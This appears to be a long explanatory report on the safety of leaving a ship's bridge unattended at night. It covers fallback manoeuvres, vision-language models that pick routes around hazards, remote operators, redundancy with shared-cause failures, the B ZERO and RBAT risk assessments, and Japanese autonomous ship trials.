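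Without the anchor, the stopped ship would reach the shoal after 4 hours and 19 minutes, compared with 40 minutes if it had not stopped. In a gale that pushed it at 4 knots, it would have about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the anchor might not hold.

Here the ship slows down as soon as the steering fails, then stops because nobody answers. If it had kept its speed for 20 minutes while waiting for the officer, it would have stopped only 3.1 miles from the shoal. After about 32 minutes, it could no longer have stopped in time at this rate.

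One person missing the alarm is more likely than everybody missing it. Suppose the master wakes at minute 1 and is ready 16 minutes later, as in the sample schedule. By then the ship has stopped, and the master has hours to deal with the problem. The crew can go to the steering gear compartment and try to move the rudder from there, as they practise in emergency drills. Nobody could do this on an uncrewed ship.

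The same response would be dangerous in a busy lane. With its rudder stuck, the ship may swing unpredictably while its engine runs in reverse, and other ships would have to avoid it. The bow thruster might help control the swing at low speed, but not in strong wind.

### When the danger is a matter of meaning

A fallback can begin only if something on board detects the problem. Radar and collision-avoidance software work mainly with positions and movements. They can show a small buoy with clear water around it, but not that the flag on the buoy means there are divers below. The software might therefore steer the ship close to a buoy that an officer would keep well clear of.

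*Foundation models on the bridge* tests whether a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text together, can help in such cases. After an alert, the system takes one camera image and marks which parts of it are water. It then draws and numbers up to 15 short, straight routes that stay on the water. The model picks a route or chooses to hold position, and briefly describes the scene and why it matters. It decides only once. If the model fails to answer properly, the boat holds position. An operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

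The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. In the first test, another language model compared each description with one written by people. The best models scored 0.87 out of 1, and the faster of them took 30 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than 6 seconds. The models recognised fires easily and did worst with the flags. Across all models, 64% of the answers about diver's flags scored in the bottom quarter of all answers.

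Choosing a route was harder than describing the scene. For each scene, at least 11 people marked the routes they found acceptable. The best system, which took a majority vote over three answers from GPT-5, picked an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes, with a delay of about 16 seconds. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the route furthest to starboard in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the system's advantage over these two fixed rules is uncertain. Newer models would probably do better.

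In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, following the chosen route for a minute at 1 knot took the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire. The boat ended up 19.5 metres farther away in one scene but slightly closer in another. Keeping the same course brought it an average of 4.3 metres closer.

The sea trial used a five-metre research boat in a sheltered harbour. In five runs, the researchers raised the alert by hand when a diver's flag was nearby, the model chose a manoeuvre after about 30 seconds, and a person ashore took over. This showed that the process could work from alert to takeover, but not that the boat would have noticed the flag by itself. At 1 knot, the boat covers about 15 metres in 30 seconds. A ship at 15 knots covers about 230 metres, which is acceptable if it detects the hazard a mile away but not if the flag becomes readable only at 200 metres.

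In a separate test of automatic detection, the researchers' detector caught all ten artificial hazards but also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. It can check an image every second or two, so it would raise more than one false alarm a minute. That might be acceptable if the alarms only triggered a closer check by a second model, but not if they woke an officer.

The five people who took over in the sea trial also took part in a study of the handover. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. They had to imagine they were responsible for ten ferries. All five understood the problem at least partly and brought the boat safely to the nearest dock. But they found the model's explanations too long to read under pressure, and those who watched the camera often missed information on the map. They wanted the hazard and the boat's path drawn on the camera picture. An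 officer arriving on a dark bridge would probably want much the same, although the five participants were already awake and the officer may have just woken up.

On a ship with an unattended bridge, this kind of software is most promising as an extra precaution in the minutes before a person takes over. The researchers warn that stopping to wait for a person can increase the risk, so it helps that the software can choose between stopping and moving away. But the software needs a clear image, and the study didn't cover darkness, rain or glare.

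### A watchkeeper ashore

A person in a remote operations centre could respond while the on-call officer is still dressing. In the second part of their study, Øie and colleagues examined how such a centre might work. In their scenario, one bridge operator and one engine operator supervise three identical uncrewed container ships, each 80 metres long, sailing between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark.

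The operators have radar, electronic charts, AIS, depth readings and live camera pictures, and can override the navigation system at any time. A large screen shows the most important information and alarms, and the operators open other displays when they need details. They can't feel the ship's motion or go and look at a broken pump. They also depend largely on the same sensors as the software, so if spray covers the camera and the radar misses a small boat, they probably won't see the boat either.

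Øie and colleagues worried most about objects that the system fails to detect, because these raise no alarm. An operator might notice such an object on a camera, but could also miss it while dividing their attention between three ships. These ships are also less able to detect their own limits than the A3-B1 ships in the first part of the study, so they need more active supervision.

A crewed ship with an unattended bridge is in a better position, because the operator only has to keep it safe until the on-call officer is ready. The operator can also brief the officer by voice. This may help, since the captains surveyed by Wróbel et al. rated handovers from colleagues more highly than alarms.

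Only one person should be able to steer at a time. Otherwise the operator at the centre could turn to starboard while the newly arrived officer on the ship turned to port. Under the MASS Code, both the centre and the ship should show clearly who has control. The Code also provides for joint drills, which should include handovers at night.

### How many ships can one person follow?

What keeps the ship safe depends on whether the operator watches continuously or waits for a call. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes between backup and standby operators. A backup operator evaluates the incoming information and decides whether to step in, while a standby operator waits until the system asks for help. A standby operator can serve more ships but won't catch problems that the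 system misses.

Even a standby operator can cover only so many ships. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ship calls once at a random time in an eight-hour night and needs the operator for 30 minutes, until its own officer is ready. If the operator covers three ships, about 12% of calls will come while another ship still needs help. With ten ships, the figure is about 43%. Bad weather would increase the overlap, because ships in the same area would tend to call at the same time.

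According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, Veitch and colleagues found in 2024 that operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than one. Having 20 rather than 60 seconds to respond also made a material difference to how well they took over. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) concluded from experiments on automated inland vessels that takeovers could last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. This is still far quicker than waking an officer, and it fits Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of less than a minute. But *Foundation models on the bridge* reports no known published demonstration of one person reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions.

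Øie and colleagues suggest strict limits on how many ships an operator may steer manually at once. They also want an off-duty operator on call in case the one on watch falls ill or has too much to do. That is sensible, but if the off-duty operator is asleep at home, someone or something must wake them, as with a sleeping crew member, and they have farther to travel to the controls.

### When the link fails

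Shore staff can monitor the ship only while it is connected. In 2020, Øie and colleagues assumed a fast, stable satellite link that they acknowledged did not yet exist. Under the MASS Code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary if the connection is lost or deteriorates.

A ship with a crew can also wake the on-call officer when it loses the link. If the shore watch was a condition for leaving the bridge empty, it should do this even when no other vessel is near. For the next 16 to 32 minutes, nobody is keeping watch, ashore or on board, but the ship will usually be safe because nothing else has gone wrong. It could ignore interruptions of a few seconds so that a poor connection doesn't keep waking the officer at night.

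Losing the link to shore during a navigation emergency is especially dangerous. A power failure on board could cause both by disabling the radar and the satellite antenna. The ship must therefore be able to reach a fallback state without help from shore.

A failure at the centre affects every ship it supervises. Øie and colleagues recommend a second workstation in another place and a button that puts the whole fleet into a fallback state. They also recommend that the fleet enter this state automatically if the centre loses power, and that the other ships enter it after a critical event on one of them. This last measure frees the operator to deal with one emergency, but it could leave three ships stopped on the busy route between the North Sea and the Baltic. It would be safer for each ship to select a fallback that suits its position, which for one of them might mean leaving the traffic lane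 before stopping.

### Does this solve the problem or move it?

A standby operator solves part of the problem. When the system recognises that it needs help, somebody can respond within about a minute instead of half an hour, and nobody has to watch a screen all night. In the head-on encounter at 18 knots each, the ship could then call at 3.6 miles instead of the 22 it needs with the slower response. But if the system misses a fishing boat, the operator gets no call, and the boat is in as much danger as it would be with no operator on standby.

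To catch such misses, an operator has to watch the ship continuously, probably one ship at a time. This moves the officer of the watch into an office, where staying attentive is just as hard. It helps that the operator goes home after work, and that a centre in Singapore could watch a ship in the Atlantic during Singapore's daytime while the crew sleeps. But the owner has to pay for another watchkeeper, who sees less than an officer on the bridge.

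The standby operator is therefore the more plausible choice for most owners. They can count on the operator to respond faster to alerts, but not to keep a look-out, so they still have to show that the ship's own sensors and software rarely miss anything dangerous.

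## Can redundancy and technical measures replace continuous supervision?

Equipment does some of a watchkeeper's work better than a person does, especially noticing faults in the ship itself. Its main weakness is that the sensors or software can miss an object outside the ship, and then no alarm sounds and no backup starts. Extra copies of the same equipment don't solve this. The operators of the latest autonomous ships haven't published how often people had to step in.

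### Four things a watchkeeper supplies

Computers already detect equipment faults well, since they can compare hundreds of readings a second and don't get bored. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that its satellite receiver had lost its signal. The ship had a second positioning system that showed a different position, and an automatic comparison of the two would have exposed the error long before the ship ran aground.

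Faults that produce believable data are harder to catch. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) describes a method that DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency to assess autonomous ships. In one of its examples, a thruster controller receives commands that are wrong even though they arrive on time, uncorrupted and within the expected range. The controller can't detect this by itself, so another device has to monitor the ship's actual movement, as an officer does by looking out of the window.

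A watchkeeper also notices unexpected things outside the ship. When equipment misses one of these, it usually gives no warning. A broken radar can raise an alarm, but Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that kayaks and similar craft may not appear on radar even when it is working, so no collision alarm sounds. Cameras help, but only if the software recognises what they show.

Judgement under Rule 2, the good-seamanship rule, is harder still to automate. Øie and colleagues recommend verifying that the navigation system complies with Rule 2, with Rule 8 on acting early and visibly, and with Rule 17 on what to do when the other ship fails to give way. Engineers can turn Rules 8 and 17 into test scenarios with distances and times. Rule 2 also covers precautions that nobody has listed, so a system that passes many test scenarios may still fail in a new one. Øie and colleagues acknowledge that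 a control system may be unable to predict every event. Judgement matters less with only one other ship within 20 miles than it does in a strait, which is a good reason to leave the bridge unattended only in quiet waters.

The fourth is talking to other ships. Software can transcribe speech and speak standard phrases, but the crew of a fishing boat may speak an unfamiliar language or ask something the designers didn't expect. Ships can usually avoid each other without talking, because the collision regulations set out what each must do. A distress call does need a person to decide how to help, but a digital distress alert can wake the officer. Øie and colleagues also want the designers to define a fallback state for when communication fails.

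### When two units share a cause

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform the same function. Suppose each of two radars has a 0.01 probability of failing on a given night. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A ship that sails 300 nights a year would lose both about once every 33 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each radar's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers often write this share as β, and the probability p that one unit fails then gives

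probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times what it would be if the radars failed independently. The same ship would now lose both radars about once in three years.

| Number of units | No shared causes | 1 failure in 100 has a shared cause | 1 failure in 10 has a shared cause |
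|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If a tenth of radar failures come from causes the units share, adding a third radar hardly helps. Reducing that fraction to a hundredth cuts the risk of losing both existing radars to less than a fifth of what it was. An owner with money for only one improvement should therefore usually make the two radars more independent, for example by giving them different power supplies, rather than buy a third.

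Ships have many such shared causes of failure. A blackout can stop the radars, cameras and computers at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals that every positioning receiver on board needs. It can also disturb AIS, because ships broadcast positions they get from satellite receivers. Fog blinds all the cameras at once, leaving a ship that relied on cameras and radar with radar alone. Kvinnesland and colleagues add fire, flooding, lightning and the loss of cooling in a control room.

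Software is a particular problem for redundancy because every copy of a program has the same mistakes. A second computer running the same collision-avoidance program can take over if the first breaks, but a programming mistake will make both take the same wrong turn in the same traffic. Programs written separately by two teams may still both fail in a situation that their shared specification leaves out. Kvinnesland and colleagues similarly note that satellite receivers of different designs may react alike to unexpected input.

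Using two different methods gives better protection. An inertial navigation system estimates position from the ship's acceleration and rotation, so jamming doesn't affect it, although its error grows with time. An officer looking out of the window also detects things differently from radar, but less so if the officer spends the watch looking at the radar screen.

### Spare machinery, and someone to repair it

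In his doctoral thesis at the University of Southern Denmark, *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, Stig Eriksen (2021) found through case studies that redundant machinery can significantly reduce the probability of failure on unmanned ships, but only up to a point. Some failures are hard to foresee, some affect several units together, and nobody is on board to repair what breaks. He concluded that reliability is "a very serious obstacle" for unmanned ships.

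A ship with an unattended bridge largely avoids the repair problem because an engineer is still on board. As an invented example, suppose a cooling pump fails on average once in 1,000 days, and one of a pair fails halfway through a 20-day crossing. Without repairs, the other pump has about a 1% chance of failing in the remaining ten days. If the engineer repairs the first pump within a day, the chance of the second failing before then is only 0.1%. The engineer can do this and still sleep through most nights, as long as the alarm works and spare parts are on board.

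Eriksen also found that maintenance is a poor candidate for automation and takes a lot of work on large ships. He sees considerable potential for automation on small ships and limited potential on large ones. An unattended bridge, however, may suit large ships better, because they spend long periods on the open ocean, where the bridge could be empty, and would keep their engineers anyway. Many small ships stay near the coast, where they most need an officer. Owners who use the empty bridge to reduce the crew lose some of this advantage, because deck officers also do maintenance.

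### Cross-checks, self-diagnosis and a supervising system

Øie and colleagues propose technical measures for ships whose officers may be away from the bridge. The system should compare input from different types of sensors and give more weight to the more reliable ones. Sensors should diagnose their own faults. Each subsystem should report its condition to a master system, which tracks the ship's overall state and starts a fallback when necessary.

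When a ship's navigation system compares position sources, it should count receivers that depend on the same signals as one source. Suppose a ship has two satellite receivers and one inertial system, and someone broadcasts false satellite signals (spoofing). Both receivers would give the same wrong position, and a majority vote would reject the correct position from the inertial system. In their hazard log, Øie and colleagues suggest checking the position against radar, laser or visual bearings, but in mid-ocean there is no land to take bearings on. An error of a mile or two is usually harmless there, as long as somebody corrects it before the ship approaches the coast.

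A master system can also catch combinations of small faults. A cargo hatch that doesn't seal properly may be harmless in port, and a poor route may be harmless in calm weather, but together they could sink the ship in a storm. An officer who sees two minor alarms on different days may not connect them, whereas a master system could if its designers had thought of that combination.

These measures have drawbacks. More sensors can produce more alarms, and Øie and colleagues warn that overworked crews may acknowledge them without fixing the cause. They also want to prevent crews from updating software or changing the basic settings at sea, and to have an independent party check the navigation system. After any change, the system would need thorough testing before anyone used it again. These precautions are sensible because a software fault can affect every copy at once.

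Øie and colleagues add that on ships like these, much of the redundancy consists of a person stepping in when the automation fails. So the sleeping officer is part of the backup, and how likely that officer is to take over in time matters a great deal.

### The B ZERO risk assessment

The German B ZERO project has tried to calculate how leaving the bridge empty affects overall risk. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023) compares the project's system with a conventional bridge. It covers only collision and foundering (here meaning sinking in dangerous weather) on the open sea. It assumes that accidents would be equally severe with either bridge, so it compares only how often they would happen.

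Their model has two parts. In the first, 63 fault trees combine the failures of individual components to estimate how likely a whole function is to fail. In the second, event trees follow what happens after a blackout or a machinery failure, and also what happens when neither occurs. For a collision on a ship with an empty bridge, the steps are roughly these:

1. Another ship is on a collision course, and the B ZERO ship has to manoeuvre.
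2. The automatic look-out, the collision-avoidance software or the controller fails.
3. The officer does not take over successfully, or does not manoeuvre.
4. The other ship does not get out of the way.

The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in an accident. For the conventional bridge, Yildiz and colleagues used event trees from a 2015 master's thesis on unmanned bulk carriers. These are some of the inputs for B ZERO:

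| Failure | Assumed probability | About |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's takeover | 0.0479 | 1 in 21 |
| GPS | 0.0285 | 1 in 35 |
| Collision-avoidance software | 0.0258 | 1 in 39 |
| Human error | 0.0232 | 1 in 43 |
| Alarm | 0.00108 | 1 in 930 |
| Radar | 0.00104 | 1 in 960 |
| Automatic detection of objects | 0.000229 | 1 in 4,400 |

The software inputs come from preliminary tests and expert opinion. For equipment, Yildiz and colleagues mostly used published failure rates, some of them old. The figures for leaking pipes, for example, come from a 1987 study of nuclear reactors, and those for watchkeepers who are asleep, drunk or distracted come from 1993 work on ships hitting offshore platforms.

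The results favour the empty bridge in all but one case:

| Accident and starting event | Empty bridge | Conventional bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, blackout | 3.4 in 10 million | 1.2 in 10 million |
| Collision, machinery failure | 3.7 in 10 million | 11.1 in 10 million |
| Collision, total | 7.1 in 10 million | 12.2 in 10 million |
| Foundering, blackout | 3.8 in 10,000 | 31.6 in 10,000 |
| Foundering, machinery failure | 3.8 in 10,000 | 47.9 in 10,000 |
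| Foundering, total | 7.6 in 10,000 | 79.6 in 10,000 |

The total collision probability is about 40% lower with the empty bridge than with a conventional one, and the foundering probability is about 90% lower. Yildiz and colleagues explain that on a conventional bridge a crew failure alone may cause an accident, whereas with B ZERO both the system and the crew have to fail.

The exception is a collision during a blackout, which is nearly three times as likely with the empty bridge. In the model, a blackout stops all the B ZERO systems, so nobody warns the crew in time about a ship on a collision course. Designers could reduce this risk with a battery-powered alarm that sounds whenever it loses the signal from the bridge. They could also run one radar on battery power.

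The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because Yildiz and colleagues give no unit of time. If they were yearly figures, about 800 of the world's roughly 100,000 merchant ships would founder every year, but the real number is in the tens. The totals may also count normal operation twice, since the tree for each starting event includes a branch in which that event doesn't happen. The comparison between the two bridges is more useful than either figure alone, but it also depends on some weak assumptions.

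The weakest assumption is that the system nearly always calls when it needs help and the officer nearly always takes over in time. Yildiz and colleagues describe no separate allowance for waking up, dressing and recovering from sleep. A simplified calculation with their inputs shows how much the assumption matters. If the collision-avoidance software fails 2.58% of the time, the system always calls, and the takeover fails 4.79% of the time, both fail about 0.12% of the time. If the system doesn't detect a tenth of these software failures, and so doesn't call in those cases, the figure triples to 0.37%. If the officer is also too late for half of the remaining calls, it rises to 1.5%, about twelve times the first result.

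Yildiz and colleagues also found in their sensitivity analysis that the officer's takeover was the most influential of the B ZERO components. Late takeovers are most likely with small boats, which the radar detects late.

The assessment is also weak because it compares an unattended bridge that has the B ZERO system only with a conventional bridge that lacks it. Installing the system and keeping an officer on the bridge would probably be safer than either arrangement in the table, provided the officer kept paying attention. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence for adding automation than for leaving the bridge unattended.

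### Counting independent safeguards with RBAT

Kvinnesland and colleagues describe the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a method that doesn't need failure probabilities. They argue that probabilities suit random breakdowns but not design mistakes, such as a missing requirement or a programming error. Such a mistake is present from the first day but stays hidden until certain circumstances trigger it, so nobody can use past failures to estimate how often it will cause one.

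RBAT instead rates each scenario on how often the ship is exposed to the hazard, how severe the worst outcome would be, and how well the safeguards would prevent it. The safeguard rating is "low" for a function with little ability to detect its own faults and "moderate" for one with good built-in fault detection. Each independent safeguard then normally raises the rating by one level, through "medium", "high" and "very high" to "extremely high".

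Kvinnesland and colleagues count a safeguard as independent only if it works whatever caused the problem and doesn't rely on the system that has just failed. Safeguards that share one way of detecting the problem count as one, such as an automatic turn and an alarm for the officer triggered by the same radar. A person counts only if they can realistically notice the problem, understand it, choose what to do and act in the time available.

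The method also distinguishes between active supervision, in which a person watches continuously, and passive supervision, in which a person waits for an alarm. Passive supervision lowers the safeguard rating by one level in many scenarios, because some problems never trigger an alarm.

Suppose a ship is sailing at 18 knots at night with nobody on the bridge. A fishing boat with four people on board is approaching, and the navigation system mistakes the boat's radar echo for waves. The worst outcome is several deaths, which RBAT classes as catastrophic. Exposure is low in most of the deep ocean and higher near fishing grounds. The built-in checks are rated moderate if the system already compares radar with cameras, but they may fail to catch the mistake.

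The on-call officer can't help at first, because the system hasn't detected a problem and so doesn't call. A separate collision alarm might detect the boat at 3 miles. That would leave just under seven minutes before the two vessels meet, but the officer needs at least 16 to take over. The alarm therefore doesn't count as a safeguard if it only wakes the officer. It could count as one if it had its own sensor and computer and could turn or stop the ship by itself.

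| Arrangement | Independent safeguards for this event | Safeguard rating |
|---|---|---|
| Empty bridge, officer on call | none | moderate |
| Empty bridge, operator ashore waiting for alarms | none | moderate |
| Empty bridge, separate detector that can turn or stop the ship | 1 | medium |
| Officer keeping a look-out on the bridge | 1 | medium |
| Officer keeping a look-out, and the separate detector | 2 | high |

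These ratings are illustrative, and another assessor might judge them differently. The separate detector would raise the empty bridge to the level of an ordinary watch that has the same navigation system without the detector. Adding the detector to the ordinary watch would raise its rating too, so the empty bridge would still be one level below the best arrangement. The detector has to work in all the conditions in which the bridge may be empty. If it relies on a camera, it cannot count towards the rating in fog, so the officer would have to be on the bridge before the fog arrived.

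Counting safeguards is simple and helps reveal alarms that look independent but aren't. It is also crude, because an alert officer, a tired officer and a detector that works 99.9% of the time each count as one safeguard if the assessor accepts them. RBAT can give extra credit for equipment built to a demanding safety standard, such as an emergency stop that counts as two levels, but has no similar way to do so for an especially good officer.

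### What recent sea trials show

Japan has gone furthest in putting autonomous ships into service. The Nippon Foundation funds and leads MEGURI2040, a programme that has equipped four ships with autonomous navigation systems. All four had passed the Japanese government's inspection by the end of March 2026, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

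The foundation describes them as equivalent to "Level 4", a term from self-driving cars. Here it means the ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The term refers to the ship's capability, not to how often the crew intervened on a real voyage or whether they left the bridge.

In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), the project's director, Satoru Kuwahara, explains that the concept is an unmanned bridge with people still on the ship. They would step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes less stable. But in his example of how to reduce a crew, the system would replace only one of the two people normally on each watch on a coastal cargo ship, leaving the other on watch.

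Similarly, after the first inspection, the ship may use the system only with people involved in all its tasks. After the second, it may sail without the developers on board, but the crew remains.

| Ship | Start of autonomous service | Was the bridge empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry for 500 passengers in the Seto Inland Sea | December 2025 | No evidence that it was; an experienced crew can override the system |
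| Genbu, a 135-metre container ship between Kobe and Tokyo | January 2026 | Not always; a photograph shows a crew member at the screens at night |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 174-metre cargo ship between Kushiro and Hitachi | March 2026 | Not published |
| Mikage, a small container ship between Kobe and Nagoya | Passed inspection in March 2026 | Not published |

The photograph is from The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026), and the information about the ferry's crew is from its *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. None of the four ships has a published count of interventions. Inconsistent wording adds to the confusion. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls the operation of Hokuren Maru No. 2 "fully crewless", although the programme's concept keeps people on board.

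These voyages are still valuable because conditions are much harder than those in which ABB or B ZERO would leave the bridge empty. The ferry sails among islands, reefs and heavy traffic, and Hokuren Maru No. 2 crosses waters with fog and many fishing boats. If the systems need few interventions there, that would be strong evidence that they can cope in quieter waters. The Japanese transport ministry plans to analyse the data as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030. It would help if the ministry published the hours under autonomous control, the hours with nobody on the bridge, and every time a person took over. It should count the times when the system asked for help separately from the times when somebody noticed a problem first, because only an officer on the bridge could have caught the second kind.

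Other projects are less advanced. NYK planned to test a system from the programme on a car carrier due for completion in March 2026, but with the crew supervising. The Korean-led project for an ore carrier is a concept study, so it has no trial results either. The classification society ABS is taking part in that study. Its chief technology officer, Patrick Ryan, told MarineLink that the complexity comes more from how automation, ship design and conditions interact than from any single system.

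### How many hours would prove parity?

Even a long trial without an accident may prove little, because serious accidents are rare. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the number of accident-free hours needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a chosen limit is

hours needed = −ln(0.05) / limit ≈ 3 / limit

Suppose conventional ships have one serious navigational accident per million hours on the open sea (an invented figure). To show that the rate is no higher with an empty bridge, an owner would need 3 million hours of such operation without an accident. A ship that leaves its bridge empty for eight hours on 250 nights a year accumulates 2,000 hours annually, so this would take 1,500 ship-years. That is 15 years for a fleet of 100 ships, or 375 years for a fleet of four.

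An accident during the trial makes it longer:

| Accidents during the trial | Hours needed | Years for 100 ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 31 |

The test is also hard to pass. If the empty bridge were exactly as safe as the conventional one, the fleet would average three accidents in 3 million hours and have only a 5% chance of passing by having none. If it were twice as safe, the chance of passing would be 22%. Even if it were ten times as safe, the fleet would fail about a quarter of the time.

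The trial could need even more hours. Accidents are rarer on the open sea than near the coast, and if the true rate on the open sea were one in 10 million hours, the trial would need to be ten times as long. A major software update would also weaken the evidence, because the earlier hours came from a different version.

Regulators will therefore have to use events that happen more often. Suppose an officer on the bridge records every vessel that the system should have noticed but didn't. To show that this happens less than once in 1,000 hours, the owner needs 3,000 hours without such a miss, which one ship could collect in a year and a half. The officer has to be awake and independent of the system. The officer will miss some vessels too, so camera and radar recordings would help to check both. Most misses wouldn't have led to a collision, so the result would not be an accident rate. But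 a system that often misses vessels is clearly not ready, and regulators could find that out without waiting 15 years.

Simulation is an inexpensive way to test the system in thousands of rare encounters, such as two ships crossing when a radar fails. It can't show how the system handles a situation that nobody thought to simulate, so it should supplement time at sea rather than replace it.

### The case for replacement

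Supporters propose an empty bridge only in good weather on the open sea, where traffic is thin and a ship usually has time to wait for help, so they don't need to show that equipment can replace a watchkeeper everywhere. The watchkeeper they would replace may be tired, bored or asleep, with the watch alarm switched off. The system watches all night, and the crew stays on board to make repairs and handle whatever the system cannot.

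Supporters of an unattended bridge can also argue that the risk over the whole voyage matters more than the risk while the bridge is empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 accidents happen on the open sea and 90 near the coast. If better sleep helped officers avoid 10% of the coastal accidents, those would fall from 90 to 81. Accidents on the open sea could then rise from 10 to 19 before the total increased.

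This is a good argument, but it depends on officers getting the extra sleep. Frequent alarms or a smaller crew could cancel the benefit. An owner could also let officers sleep more by hiring another officer, which would add no risk at sea. The trade-off is also less fair to some people, because the crew of a small fishing boat in mid-ocean would bear more of the added risk while the ship and people near the coast would get most of the benefit. The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* reports that research by The Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, found that technology can shift risk without removing it.

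### The case against

Opponents can accept the points above about good sensors and spare equipment and still object that most of the backups depend on the system detecting a problem. If it misclassifies a boat as a wave, it doesn't slow down, wake the officer or call the operator ashore. An officer on the bridge might see the boat's light without any alarm. The officer may also notice something the system wasn't designed to detect, such as a person waving from a yacht that is not in the ship's way. Nobody has counted how often this safeguard works, so its value can't be calculated.

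Supporters can reply that the officer isn't a dependable safeguard against such events either. A person on watch at 3 a.m. will miss many unlit boats, and a thermal camera may detect some of them. Engineers can test a detector on the same recording repeatedly, correct its mistakes and install the improved version on every ship. If the second detector uses a different kind of sensor and can turn or stop the ship by itself, a single miss is no longer enough to cause a collision.

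The reply works fairly well for boats and other solid objects, since engineers can measure how often a detector finds them, but less well for the person waving from the yacht. A camera may show the yacht clearly and the software may steer safely around it, yet the ship would have sailed past people who needed help, and this failure would not appear in collision statistics.
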